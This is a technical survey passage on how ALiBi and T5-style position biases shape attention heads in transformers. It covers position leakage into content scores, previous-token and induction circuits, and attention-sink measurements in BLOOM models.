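Separate biases for each layer show in more detail how heads differ. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech*, used them in a speech model with six decoder layers of 16 heads. The self-attention biases started from random values. After training, some decoder heads focused on the recent past, while others covered everything up to the maximum distance of 128 steps. In the encoder, which receives the text as speech sounds, many heads had peaks away from the current position, at various scales. Battenberg and colleagues suggest that these peaks may help with tasks such as forming syllables, but they did not test this.

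Their model also contains four heads with no content score, so their attention pattern depends only on the learned bias. These heads help track which part of the text the model is currently speaking. They put most of their weight on the current position in the text and the one after it, which is what a head would need to determine whether to move forward.

When a head has both terms, removing each in turn shows how much it matters. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* did this in an encoder with six layers of six heads. Its attention logit has three parts: a content score, a T5-style bias, and a third score computed from a separate set of vectors for absolute position. For each head, the paper removed one part at a time before the softmax and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and resulting attention patterns,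 averaged over 500 documents. This divergence is zero when the two patterns are identical, so a bias with the same value at every distance would correctly count as having no influence.

None of the 36 heads depended mainly on the T5-style bias. Nine specialised in matching content, and absolute position strongly affected the rest. The bias mostly supported the content-matching heads. In two heads in the last layer, it kept tokens from attending to themselves, so they could attend to similar tokens elsewhere in the text. An ALiBi head with the same job would have to suppress the current token through its content scores.

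This encoder had another source of position information, so a model with only a T5 bias might rely on that bias more heavily. The paper also scaled the three influences within each head, so the values show their relative size within a head but not their absolute size. The method would carry over directly to ALiBi. Removing the content score from an ALiBi head leaves exactly its positional kernel, so the divergence between the head's attention patterns with and without that score would measure how much its behaviour depends on content. Researchers could calculate this divergence for every head in MPT or Falcon-RW without further training and check whether it varies with slope.

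## Can position still get into the content score?

Removing the content score from an ALiBi head leaves its positional kernel, but whatever disappears can be attributed to content alone only if the content score carries no information about position. The design guarantees this only in the first layer, where queries and keys come only from token embeddings. From the second layer on, the residual stream also holds the outputs of earlier heads, which can differ between positions because of position itself. This is true even though the position bias is independent of content in every layer.

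### When every token is the same

The second claim holds in every layer when the text is a single token repeated, with no special token at the start. ALiBi and T5 add no position vectors, so every position starts with the same embedding.

Now suppose that the vectors entering some layer all equal x. Every value is then W_V x, and a head's output at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x = W_O W_V x,

because the attention weights for one query sum to 1. The bias can shift weight from one key to another, but every key supplies the same value, so the shift has no effect. LayerNorm, the MLP and the residual connection treat each position separately, so they turn equal vectors into equal vectors. The next layer therefore also receives equal vectors, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

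When the input is one token repeated, all the content scores in a head are equal and cancel in the softmax, so the attention pattern of every head in every layer is its bare kernel. The residual stream also contains no information about the input's length, so the model's prediction is the same after 5 copies of the token as after 500, apart from rounding error.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, prove the equality for models with a relative bias, ALiBi, rotary encoding or no position encoding. They were studying attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive much of a head's attention whatever their content. For ALiBi, they show that the attention weights on repeated tokens are the softmax of the biases alone. The weights therefore fall steadily with distance, so the first token gets the least and cannot be a sink. Their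 matching proposition for T5 uses the bucket number in place of a learned bias, so it does not show how a trained T5 head would behave. A head whose learned biases favoured long distances could give the first token a large weight while that token was alone in its bucket, even though the vectors would still be equal at every position.

The same paper checks the proof experimentally, though not on ALiBi. It counts a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight over a 64-token input exceeds 0.3. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which both use rotary encoding, 97% and 99% of heads have a sink on ordinary text, but none do when the input is one token repeated. GPT2-XL adds a position vector to each embedding, which breaks the symmetry, and 62% of its heads still have a sink on repeated tokens.

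Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, derive a general limit from the same fact. They choose a target function that outputs 2M at the first position and 0 at all others, whatever the input. Given n identical tokens, the model must output the same number c everywhere, so its squared error is

(2M − c)² + (n − 1)c² ≥ 4M²(1 − 1/n).

For any error M, however large, there is a function that the model cannot approximate to within M, whatever its depth or width. The theorem lets the matrix inside the softmax be any function of the input, so it covers much more than fixed or learned biases. It requires only that each row of weights sums to 1. The proposed remedy is to multiply the weights, after the softmax, by a second learned matrix that depends on distance.

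The proof covers only inputs whose tokens are all identical, and it no longer applies if even one token differs. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, a 2025 survey, therefore overstates the result when it takes it to mean that such a model cannot distinguish absolute token positions.

Luo and colleagues also trained three-layer models on sequences of random tokens, either to label each of 128 tokens with its position or to output every second token. Accuracy stayed below 60% with a T5-style bias and reached 100% with their remedy. The theorem does not predict these failures, since random tokens are not identical. They show only that a small model had trouble extracting absolute position. The second task also requires reading later tokens, which a causal mask would block, so it is a poor guide to decoders.

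### How the first token gives position away

Now let the first token differ from the rest, as it does when a model starts every text with a special token. Take a first-layer head that gives all tokens the same content score, and write v_first and v_rest for what its OV circuit copies from the two kinds of token. Counting positions from zero, the head's output at position i is

v_rest + w_i (v_first − v_rest),

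where w_i is the weight on the first token. For ALiBi,

w_i = (1 − e^(−m)) e^(−mi) / (1 − e^(−m(i+1))).

| Head | w at position 10 | w at position 100 | w at position 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 0.089 | 0.0081 | 0.00008 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/16 | 0.065 | 0.00012 | under 10^(−28) |
| ALiBi, slope 1/2 | 0.0027 | under 10^(−22) | under 10^(−200) |

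As the position i grows, the output moves along a straight line from v_first towards v_rest, so its place on that line gives i. This works even though the bias depends only on distance, because a token's distance to the first token is its absolute position.

A head in the second layer reads these outputs, so its key at position j includes w_j times a fixed vector, and its content score includes a term proportional to w_j. If this term is 10 × w_j for some query, a key at position 10 gains 0.89 and a key at position 100 gains 0.08, a difference of 0.81 in favour of the earlier key. With a slope of 1/256, the bias favours the later key by 90/256, or 0.35. If the rest of the content score is equal, the head attends more to the earlier key only because of its position, but the log-odds formula attributes that preference to content.

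Such a signal fades with distance from the start. At position 1,000, w is 0.00008 in the gentlest head. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding so small a multiple of one vector to another of similar length would usually change nothing. In this simple case, the leak is therefore useful over the first few hundred tokens and negligible after that. In T5, by contrast, once the first token is in a decoder head's last bucket, its weight falls roughly as 1/i, as it would with no bias.

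The leak is much larger when the first token has a higher content score than the others. If its score is 5 higher, the three weights for slope 1/256 become 0.94, 0.55 and 0.012. Trained ALiBi models do learn to give the first token a higher content score. In small models that Gu, Pang and colleagues trained, 20.8% of heads had a first-token sink with ALiBi, compared with 18.2% with rotary encoding and 20.4% with no position encoding, even though ALiBi penalises the first token more than any other.

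The first token is also an unusually steady reference point, because under a causal mask it attends only to itself, so its vector in each layer depends only on which token it is. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, confirmed this in two rotary models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The first position's vector did not vary across eight prompts with the same start token in any layer they measured. The argument depends only on the causal mask, so it applies to ALiBi too.

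Distance can also leak into the content score, even without a special first token. Two neighbouring positions average over almost the same earlier tokens, so a head's outputs there are similar. For an ALiBi head with equal content scores, far from the start of a text, the output at one position is e^(−m) times the output at the previous position plus a share of the new token's value. If the values of different tokens vary independently around zero, the correlation between the outputs at positions i and j is e^(−m|i−j|), the same factor by which the bias multiplies attention. If a later head's QK circuit matches these averages against each other, its content scores will be higher for nearby tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information in models with no explicit encoding to the similarity of nearby embeddings.

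### What trained models contain

The clearest evidence that a causal model can infer position comes from models with no position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers on 1,024-token texts. Perplexity was 13.10 without an encoding, close to the 13.05 with learned position vectors, though ALiBi did better at 12.51. In bidirectional encoders, which have no causal mask, perplexity on hidden words was 147 without an encoding, compared with 4.0 for ALiBi.

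Haviv and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict a token's position from its vector in each layer. In the model without an encoding, the probe did no better than chance in the first layer but became informative within four layers. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as in the model with learned position vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the text, as expected if the signal comes from something like w_i. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each position.

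On the same probe, the ALiBi model appeared to hold less positional information than the model without an encoding. The table above suggests one reason: with no bias, a uniform head at position 1,000 still gives the first token a weight of 0.001, about 12 times as much as the ALiBi head with the gentlest slope. The ALiBi model also has less to gain from computing position, since every head already has a bias. The probe cannot separate these explanations. It also measures only what another network can extract, which the attention heads may not use.

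Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove two results about what a later head could do with it. First, a causal transformer with no encoding and a start token can write absolute position into the residual stream in its first layer. Second, if that information survives, a head in any later layer can compute a dot product of the form

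q_i · k_j = (a function of content) + (a function of i − j).

So a content score can contain an additive position bias. If the keys in an ALiBi model contained a coordinate proportional to j, a head could add cj to its content score and behave as though its slope were m + c. A negative c would cancel some or all of the built-in penalty. The kernel computed from m would then be wrong for that head. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist in a model without a position encoding, but not that training finds them in an ALiBi model, where the position signal also fades faster.

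Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns between models of about 107 million parameters to see what a model learns without a position encoding. The patterns of the model without an encoding were most like those of the model with the T5 bias and least like those of models with position vectors or rotary encoding. However, their measure takes the closest pair of heads in each layer, so one similar pair is enough to make two layers look alike.

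For a large ALiBi model, the best measurement is by Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They split each residual stream vector into four parts:

h_c,t = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_c,t.

Here c is the text and t is the position. The first part is the overall mean. The second, pos_t, is the average vector at position t over all texts, minus the overall mean. Similarly, ctx_c is the average vector for text c over all its positions, minus the overall mean. The last part is what remains. If position had no effect on the vectors, pos_t would be close to zero.

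They applied this to BLOOM-560M on 512-token samples of web text and, after removing the overall mean, compared the size of the positional part with that of the whole vectors. The ratio was 0.012 at the embeddings, where BLOOM adds no position vectors, so this figure is a rough estimate of the noise. The ratio was 0.138 at the next layer listed, between 0.19 and 0.39 in the nine layers after that, and 0.589 in the last one listed. Averaged over layers, it was 0.30 for BLOOM, 0.84 for GPT-2, which does add position vectors, and 0.14 for the rotary model Llama 2.

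These ratios show that BLOOM's residual stream contains information about position. They compare the strongest direction in each set of vectors, so 0.30 does not mean that position accounts for 30% of the variance. Song and Zhong left the first token out of the measurements, so its unusual vector does not explain the result. The typical openings of web pages do not explain it either, because BLOOM's positional vectors still traced a smooth curve from one position to the next on random tokens.

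Position and topic also overlap somewhat more in BLOOM than in GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between the pos and ctx vectors was 0.158 in BLOOM and 0.051 in GPT-2, with about 0.1 expected by chance. Treating position and topic as nearly separate directions is therefore a rougher approximation in BLOOM than in GPT-2.

The newest measurement on a T5-style bias comes from *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. One of its baselines was a six-layer encoder with that bias and no position vectors. A linear probe for absolute position explained 17% of the variance after the first layer, 50% after the second, between 42% and 46% in the next three, and 22% after the last. The paper describes this encoder as largely unable to encode absolute position, which is fair compared with the 99% that the probe reached in the early layers of an encoder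 with position vectors. But 50% is still a lot for an analyst who wants content scores free of position. The encoder has no causal mask, and in the paper's version of the bias, the values for the special tokens at the two ends of the text don't depend on distance, so a head cannot use the bias to measure how far away those tokens are. Their share of attention can still vary with position, because the biases on the ordinary tokens add up differently depending on how many lie on each side of the query.

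### Measuring the leak in each head

Finding position in the residual stream does not show that a particular head uses it, because the head's W_Q and W_K may not read from the directions that hold it. Ruscio and colleagues come closest to testing this for single heads. They fit a head's logits with one free value for each distance, then add the absolute positions i and j as predictors and measure how much more variance the fit explains. The largest increase for any head was 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B. In the Llama model, the average increase was about the same on random tokens as on ordinary text.

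All of these models use rotary encoding, and the method needs some changes for ALiBi. Its free value for each distance would absorb any leak of distance into the content score, which is part of what the analyst wants to find in an ALiBi model. The regression can also count a shift shared by all of a query's keys, although softmax removes it. Ruscio and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the causal mask, through the softmax denominator, but a layer's denominator is computed after its logits and cannot change them. If the regression is on logits, as they describe it, the mask can affect the result only through what earlier layers wrote.

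In an ALiBi or T5 model, an analyst can work directly on the dot product before the model adds the bias.

1. Build many inputs of equal length, each with the model's usual first token followed by tokens drawn at random according to their frequency in ordinary text. Record every query and key in the head.
2. Compute the content scores. Leave out the first token as a key, because it is always the same token, and distance 0, because there the query and key come from the same token. Then subtract each query's mean score over its remaining keys, since softmax ignores any constant.
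3. Average the result over inputs for each pair of positions, giving s̄_ij. The head's leak share is the sum of s̄_ij² over all pairs, divided by the average over inputs of the same sum for the individual scores.

The share is 0 if position has no systematic effect on the scores, and 1 if the scores are the same for every input. With C inputs, chance alone contributes about 1/C, or 0.001 for a thousand inputs. The first layer can be used as a check, because the share for its heads should be no higher than this chance level.

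The test uses random tokens because ordinary text would give a false positive. "York" often follows "New", so a first-layer head that scores this pair highly has a higher average content score at distance 1, even though no position has leaked into the score. The test is still worth repeating on ordinary text, because the model may behave differently there. The first-layer heads then show roughly how much such word pairs affect the result.

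To see what kind of position dependence a head has learned, the analyst can fit s̄_ij with one constant per query and one value f for each distance. The part that f explains is a hidden position bias, and adding f to the built-in bias gives the head's effective kernel. A term cj in the content score would change the kernel's slope, for the same reason that BLOOM's code can use mj in place of a distance penalty. The residual depends on absolute position, like the 10 × w_j in the earlier example.

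Song and Zhong's decomposition helps to trace the source. Write each query as its average at that position, q̄_i, plus a remainder q̃_i, and do the same for the keys. Before the subtraction in step 2, the average content score is exactly

(q̄_i · k̄_j + average of q̃_i · k̃_j) / √d,

without the division by √d in T5. The first term comes from position vectors that the model has built for itself, as in the first-token leak. The second comes from neighbouring positions having similar vectors. The two mixed products, q̃_i · k̄_j and q̄_i · k̃_j, average to zero over inputs but not within any one input. They are present if, say, some words attend more readily to early keys than others do, so the analyst should report their size separately. Song and Zhong plotted all four products for two BLOOM heads, but there appears to be no published survey of every head in an ALiBi model.

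A leak share doesn't measure how much the leak affects attention, which depends on the slope. A given difference in content score offsets more distance when the slope is gentle, so a leak could most easily make the kernel misleading in heads with gentle slopes.

The analyst can test how much the leak affects the model's predictions by subtracting s̄_ij from the head's content scores during a run. This is more precise than trying to erase position from the residual stream. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B, their leakage measure fell by only 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads lowered it by 17%.

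The test leaves out a token's position within its sentence. Sentences start at different points in different texts, so averaging over texts removes this information, and random tokens have no sentences. Models do track it, however. In the encoder with the T5-style bias, a linear probe explained 50% to 68% of the variance in how far through its sentence or line a token was. In the same paper's model with separate streams for position and meaning, nearly all of this information was in the meaning stream. A head that uses this information to find the start of a sentence is responding to punctuation and wording, which the content score is supposed to reflect.

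## Can these models build a previous-token head and an induction circuit?

When a text contains "A B" and later "A", the induction circuit predicts B. Its previous-token head has to attend from B to A by distance alone, and it records A at B's position. Its induction head then has to find that record by content, at almost any distance. The circuit therefore tests both parts of the attention logit, the position bias and the query-key product.

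ALiBi heads with gentle slopes suit the lookup that an induction head performs. With a slope of 1/256, a token 100 places back gets half of the attention if its content score is about 6 higher than those of the other tokens. A previous-token head is harder to build, because ALiBi's position bias is always higher for the current token than for the previous one.

### Why position alone cannot select the previous token

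*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) defines a previous-token head as one that can put arbitrarily close to 100% of its attention on the previous token, in texts up to any chosen length. The paper proves that rotary encoding allows such a head. The head gives every position the same query and makes every key equal to that query rotated by one step, so the dot product is highest at distance 1. Increasing the norm of these vectors sharpens the peak without limit. Gemma 7B, a rotary model, has a first-layer previous-token head that comes close to this construction. The paper leaves ALiBi to future work.

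The calculation for ALiBi does not seem to be in the literature, but it follows from the kernel formula. With equal content scores, far from the start of a text, the current token gets 1 − e^(−m) of the attention and the previous token gets

(1 − e^(−m)) e^(−m).

With the bias alone, the steepest head of a 16-head ALiBi model (slope 0.707) puts 51% of its attention on the current token and 25% on the previous one. Changing the slope would not help, since the previous token's share never exceeds 1/4. Larger query and key weights would not help either, because the bias is added to the query-key product and does not scale with them.

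This would break the induction circuit. If each position's record holds twice as much about its own token as about the one before, an induction head matching on A will attend to the earlier A instead of the B that follows it, and the model would predict another A. To avoid this, the model has to remove the current token from the record somehow.

### Suppressing the current token

A head can use its content scores to avoid the current token. In the first layer, the query and key at distance 0 come from the same token, so the head needs a token table S with strongly negative values wherever a token meets itself. If the current token's content score is lower than all the others by c, the previous token gets

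e^(−m) / (e^(−c) + e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))).

For slope 0.707, this share is 25% when c is 0 and 48% when c is 3. It stays below 1 − e^(−m), or 51%, however large c becomes, because tokens further back still receive attention. Standard slopes are below 1, so the limit is below 63% in every model that uses them.

On random tokens, no choice of first-layer weights can raise the average above this limit. The content scores of earlier tokens have the same distribution at every distance, so they cannot favour distance 1 on average. They can only add noise, which lowers the previous token's average share. When the previous token has a high content score, the softmax denominator is also unusually large, because that token has the smallest penalty of the earlier tokens.

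Suppression fails when the previous token is the same as the current one, as in "had had". In the first layer, both have the same content score, so the current token's logit is higher by m. A key with a lower logit than some other key gets at most half of the attention (a lemma in the rotary paper), so no first-layer ALiBi head can meet the strict definition. If a head suppresses keys that match the query, with slope 0.707 and c = 5, the previous "had" gets less than 1% of the attention and the word before the pair gets about 50%. In later layers, the two tokens' vectors usually differ because their contexts do, so a head can suppress the current token without suppressing the previous one.

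Suppressing the current token would be more effective with a much steeper slope. The slope would have to be at least 2.3 for the previous token to get 90% of the attention. The "Wide" models that Schröder and colleagues trained had one head per layer with slope 5.5. Such a head could give the previous token 99.6% if it suppressed the current token strongly enough, but nobody has reported whether these heads learned to do this.

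A suppressing head in the first layer should have a previous-token score near 50%, not near 100%. Text with doubled words provides a simple check, because the head's score should drop sharply on the second word of each pair.

### Subtracting the current token afterwards

A model can also let its heads attend to the current token and subtract its contribution later. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to prove that a two-layer transformer can copy long strings. Its ALiBi variant, Hard-ALiBi, gives some heads a fixed window, with no penalty inside it and no attention outside it, and leaves the other heads without a position bias. If h₁ is the output of a head that sees only the current token, and h₂ is the output of a head that averages the current and previous tokens, then 2h₂ − h₁ is exactly the previous token's value, although neither head attends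 mainly to that token.

Standard ALiBi slopes give a much rougher result. Take two first-layer heads with equal content scores and slopes m_a and m_b, where m_a is the steeper, and write x_a = e^(−m_a) and x_b = e^(−m_b). If their OV circuits have opposite signs and the right sizes, the current token cancels and a token at distance d is left with a weight of

x_b^d − x_a^d.

For slopes of 0.707 and 0.5, the weights are 0.113 at distance 1, 0.125 at distance 2 and 0.103 at distance 3, so the token two places back counts slightly more than the previous one. A third head, with slope 0.354, can cancel distance 2 as well, but the token at distance 3 then gets about −1.07 times the previous token's weight.

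The residual stream is better than a second head for cancelling the current token's contribution, because it already carries that token's vector. The induction head's W_K can read the output of one steep head and subtract the right multiple of that vector. This is like subtracting a head that attends only to the current token, as in the Hard-ALiBi construction. The previous token's share of what remains is 1 − e^(−m), the same as with perfect suppression of the current token. The method also works for repeated tokens such as "had had", because the attention weights depend only on distance. LayerNorm can make the cancellation slightly inexact by rescaling the two vectors differently.

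The table compares these options in the first layer. The last two columns give the previous token's share after the current token has gone.

| Heads per layer | Steepest slope | Equal content scores | Two steepest heads subtracted | Current token suppressed, or subtracted through the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 24% | 9% | 39% |
| 16 (BLOOM-560M) | 0.707 | 25% | 20% | 51% |
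| 32 (MPT-7B) | 0.841 | 25% | 29% | 57% |
| 64 (Falcon-RW-7B) | 0.917 | 24% | 34% | 60% |
| 112 (largest BLOOM) | 0.958 | 24% | 37% | 62% |

A 51% share of attention on the previous token is enough for induction. With slope 0.707, the record of token A is strongest one position after A, about half as strong two positions after, and a quarter as strong three positions after. Suppose the induction head turns the strongest record into a content lead of 10. The next two positions then have leads of 4.9 and 2.4, and positions with no record of A have no lead. The induction head's softmax amplifies these differences, which makes up for the first head spreading its attention over several tokens. If the induction head has slope 1/256 and the match is 250 places back in a 500-token text, the correct token gets about 97% of the attention.

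In a model that works this way, an analyst would not find a previous-token head by looking at attention patterns, because every head involved attends most to the current token. The analyst would have to look in the weights for OV circuits with opposite signs, or for an induction head that reads the current token with a negative sign. Ablation could also mislead, because removing one head of a subtracting pair might do more harm than removing both. The remaining head's output would be dominated by the current token instead of the previous one.

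### Using order that earlier layers recorded

From the second layer on, a head can also use position leakage to find the previous token, but the leak from the first token changes too little between neighbouring positions to be useful for this. In a head with slope 1/256 and equal content scores, the weights on the first token at positions 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0001. A later head would have to multiply this difference by about 10,000 to separate the two positions by one unit of content score.

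A steep first-layer head leaves a more useful signal, because its output contains the last few tokens, weighted by how recent they are. A second-layer head can subtract the current token, using the copy in the residual stream, and compare what remains with the token at each key. The previous token matches best because it has the largest remaining weight. If that match has a content score of 6 and the second head also has slope 0.707, the previous token gets about 97% of the attention, assuming that the nearby tokens all differ and have roughly orthogonal vectors. An identical token much further back would match equally well, but the steep distance penalty leaves it almost no attention. With "had had", the two copies match equally and the penalty favors the current one, so the previous one gets only about 33%.

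Such a head would pass the usual test for a previous-token head, but its position bias would not explain why, so the analyst would have to trace the content score back to the first layer. The induction head that relies on it would have to be in the third layer or later. Wang and Sato (2024) prove in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that three layers are enough for induction with no position encoding, so depth can replace a position bias altogether.

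### The T5 bias can select distance 1 directly

T5 needs none of these workarounds. Distance 1 has its own bucket in both the encoder and the decoder, and its learned bias can be higher than the one for distance 0. If it is higher than every other entry by B and the content scores are equal, a decoder query with N available keys gives the previous token

e^B / (e^B + N − 1).

With 512 keys, the previous token gets half of the attention if its bias exceeds every other key's by B = 6.2, and 99% if B = 10.8. For any chosen text length, a large enough B meets the strict definition of a previous-token head, and repeated words make no difference. An analyst can find such a head by computing its kernel from the table of biases, without running the model.

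T5 shares its biases across layers, so if one head has a strong peak at distance 1, the head with the same index in every other layer has it too. Those heads attend to the previous token by default and can attend elsewhere only if their content scores outweigh the bias. The smaller T5-style models described earlier had separate biases for each layer, which avoided this problem, and some of their heads did learn a bias that peaks at distance 1.

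### How the circuit forms in training

Most of the theory on this question changes ALiBi in a way that removes the difficulty. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer model with a bias of −p(d − 1) at distance d, which it calls ALiBi, but its mask also hides the current token, and p is learned. The first layer needs no content score, and the second needs no position bias. The paper proves that the error in reproducing an ideal induction head is at most a constant times e^(−p), and that training the first layer drives p to infinity. With a standard slope, e^(−p) would stay above 0.37, so the bound would guarantee little.

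Their result on the order of learning is more informative about additive biases in general. They trained the second layer on two tasks at once, copying the token two places before the last and induction. The model learned the positional task first, then plateaued before it learned induction. One reason is that the logit is linear in the position bias but contains a product of query and key weights, which grows much more slowly when all of these start close to zero. The plateau also lengthens in proportion to the length of the text. In real ALiBi models, the bias is present from the start and isn't trained, so only the explanation of why induction is learned slowly could apply.

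Wang and Sato study a two-layer model that adds to the first-layer keys a vector for each relative distance. After one gradient step on each of the relevant matrices, the first layer attends to the previous token equally strongly throughout the text. With absolute position vectors, its preference for the previous token weakens in proportion to 1/t at position t. But the position term in their model depends on the query token, so the head does not work for tokens missing from training. A scalar bias like T5's would not have this problem, because it does not depend on the query token.

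*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) has the theory closest to the T5 bias. It trains a two-layer model with learned additive biases on sequences of states that follow random transition rules. The first layer initially averages over the states. It then starts to attend slightly more to the previous state, while the second layer starts to attend slightly more to matching states. Both effects grow as the induction circuit forms. Resampling the second-to-last state removes the direct push towards the previous state. The first layer still learns to attend more to the previous state, but this effect initially grows with the square of training time.

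*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) extends the training theory to patterns of several tokens, which also involve a feed-forward layer and layer normalisation. None of these papers analyses training with ALiBi's fixed slopes when each token can attend to itself.

### What experiments have measured

The standard test uses random tokens, so that a model cannot rely on familiar phrases. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a circuit study of GPT-2 small, measured a head's previous-token score as its average attention to the token one place back. For the induction score, it repeated a random sequence once and averaged the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, 99 places back. The heads with the highest previous-token scores were in the third and fifth layers, and two of the five heads with the highest induction scores were in the sixth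 and seventh. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied a similar test to Llama-3-8B, a rotary model. About 3% of its heads scored 0.3 or more for induction, and some reached 0.98.

There appears to be no published survey of these scores for BLOOM, MPT, Falcon-RW or small ALiBi models. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* surveys BLOOM head by head, but it measures attention to the first token and how widely each head spreads its attention. The study of indirect objects in BLOOM, described in the next section, concerns a different task.

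There is good evidence that ALiBi models can do what an induction circuit does. Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 16 heads per layer and the standard slopes to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. On longer strings, these models did far better than rotary ones, but so did models with no position encoding, so the bias may not explain the improvement. Hard-ALiBi did best, copying strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell only when a string contained duplicate sequences longer than four letters, which suggests that it looked up the last five letters or so. This fits the subtraction method, but nobody has shown that the trained heads use it. The high passkey scores of BLOOM-560M, MPT-7B and Falcon-RW-7B likewise show that these models can look things up in their context, but not which heads do it.

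Gu and colleagues found scattered ablation effects in their ALiBi model, which could mean that several heads together do what a previous-token head does. But their model with a relative bias showed the same scatter, and the experiment did not test for induction.

Anyone who runs the standard test on an ALiBi model should compare each score with the head's kernel. In a 16-head model, equal content scores give previous-token scores from 25% in the steepest head down to 0.4% in the gentlest. A cutoff that suits rotary models, such as 0.9, would miss every first-layer head. The length of the repeated sequence also affects which heads can show induction. With slope 1/2, a target 99 places back needs a content lead of about 50 to get half of the attention, but one 19 places back needs only about 10, so the test should include both short and long repeats. It will still miss some heads because the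 induction score counts only identical matches, and a 2026 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that heads in later layers can also match similar tokens.

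## What have studies of BLOOM found?

BLOOM is the largest public family of models with a plain additive bias, and much of what researchers have measured inside trained ALiBi models comes from it. BigScience introduced the models in *BLOOM* (2022), which describes six sizes, all trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Dimensions per head | Steepest slope |
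|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 | 0.707 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 96 | 0.707 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 | 0.707 |
| BLOOM-3B | 30 | 32 | 960 | 80 | 0.841 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 30 | 32 | 960 | 128 | 0.841 |
| BLOOM (176B) | 70 | 112 | 7,840 | 128 | 0.958 |

The gentlest slope is 1/256 in every size. The three smallest models have the same layer count and the same 16 slopes, so heads with the same layer and head index have the same position bias in all three. The 3B and 7.1B models match each other in the same way. The paper gives one slope formula for all six models, which is right for the five smaller ones but not for the largest, because its head count, 112, is not a power of two.

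BigScience chose ALiBi for its performance. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* compared four models with 1.3 billion parameters on 27 English tasks, where random guessing would score 33.3. ALiBi averaged 43.70, compared with 41.71 for learned position vectors, 41.46 for rotary encoding and 41.23 for no position encoding. ALiBi led by two points, while the other three were within half a point of one another. No test input was longer than the training length, so extrapolation can't explain the lead. *BLOOM* adds that training went more smoothly with ALiBi. It also warns that results at this scale may not carry over to 176 billion parameters, because other researchers had found that unusually large activations emerge in models above about 6.7 billion.

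### Heads that attend to the first token

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, released in March 2026 by the independent researcher Palmer Schallon, is the only head-by-head survey of several BLOOM models. Schallon ran a prompt through each model and measured every head's BOS ("beginning of sequence") mass and attention entropy. BOS mass is the head's attention weight on the first token, averaged over all query positions. Entropy is low when the head concentrates its attention on few tokens. Schallon classifies a head as healthy if its BOS mass is at most 0.5, as a sink if it is between 0.5 and 0.95, and as dead if it is higher. A few heads are in a separate class for low entropy.

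The paper numbers heads from H0, so H15 is the last of 16. The slopes below follow from the standard schedule.

| Model | Heads fixed on the first token | Where they concentrate | Slopes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 44% | H9 to H15 | 0.031 to 0.0039 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 36% | H9 to H15 | 0.031 to 0.0039 |
| BLOOM-3B | 38% | H20 to H30 | 0.026 to 0.0046 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 31% | H21 to H30 | 0.022 to 0.0046 |

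Attention sinks recur at the same head indices in most layers, and across four models that BigScience trained separately. If sinks formed by chance, their indices would vary across layers and models. Only the slope distinguishes the heads of a layer before training, so this pattern is the best evidence so far that slopes influence what ALiBi heads learn.

The heads in the band have upper indices and gentle slopes. Schallon's appendix lists a slope of 0.7071 for H0 and 0.0039 for H15, but Schallon explains the band by saying that the upper indices have the steepest slopes and that a steep distance penalty makes a head settle on the first token. A steep penalty would instead discourage attention to the first token, which is the farthest from every later query and so receives the largest penalty.

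The appendix also states that position 0 has a penalty of zero, which may be where the confusion began. Hugging Face's BLOOM code uses the key-only form of the bias, mj. In this form the first token does get a bias of zero, but every later token gets a positive bias, so zero is the lowest bias in the row.

A better explanation is that only gentle heads can easily reach the first token. Suppose the first token has a content lead over all the others, whose scores are equal. To take half of the attention of a query i tokens later, it needs a lead of

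mi + log((1 − e^(−mi)) / (1 − e^(−m))).

For the 16-head models this gives:

| Head | Slope | Lead needed 20 tokens in | 100 tokens in | 500 tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0.707 | 14.8 | 71.4 | 354.2 |
| H5 | 0.125 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 64.6 |
| H9 | 0.031 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 19.1 |
| H12 | 0.011 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| H15 | 0.0039 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

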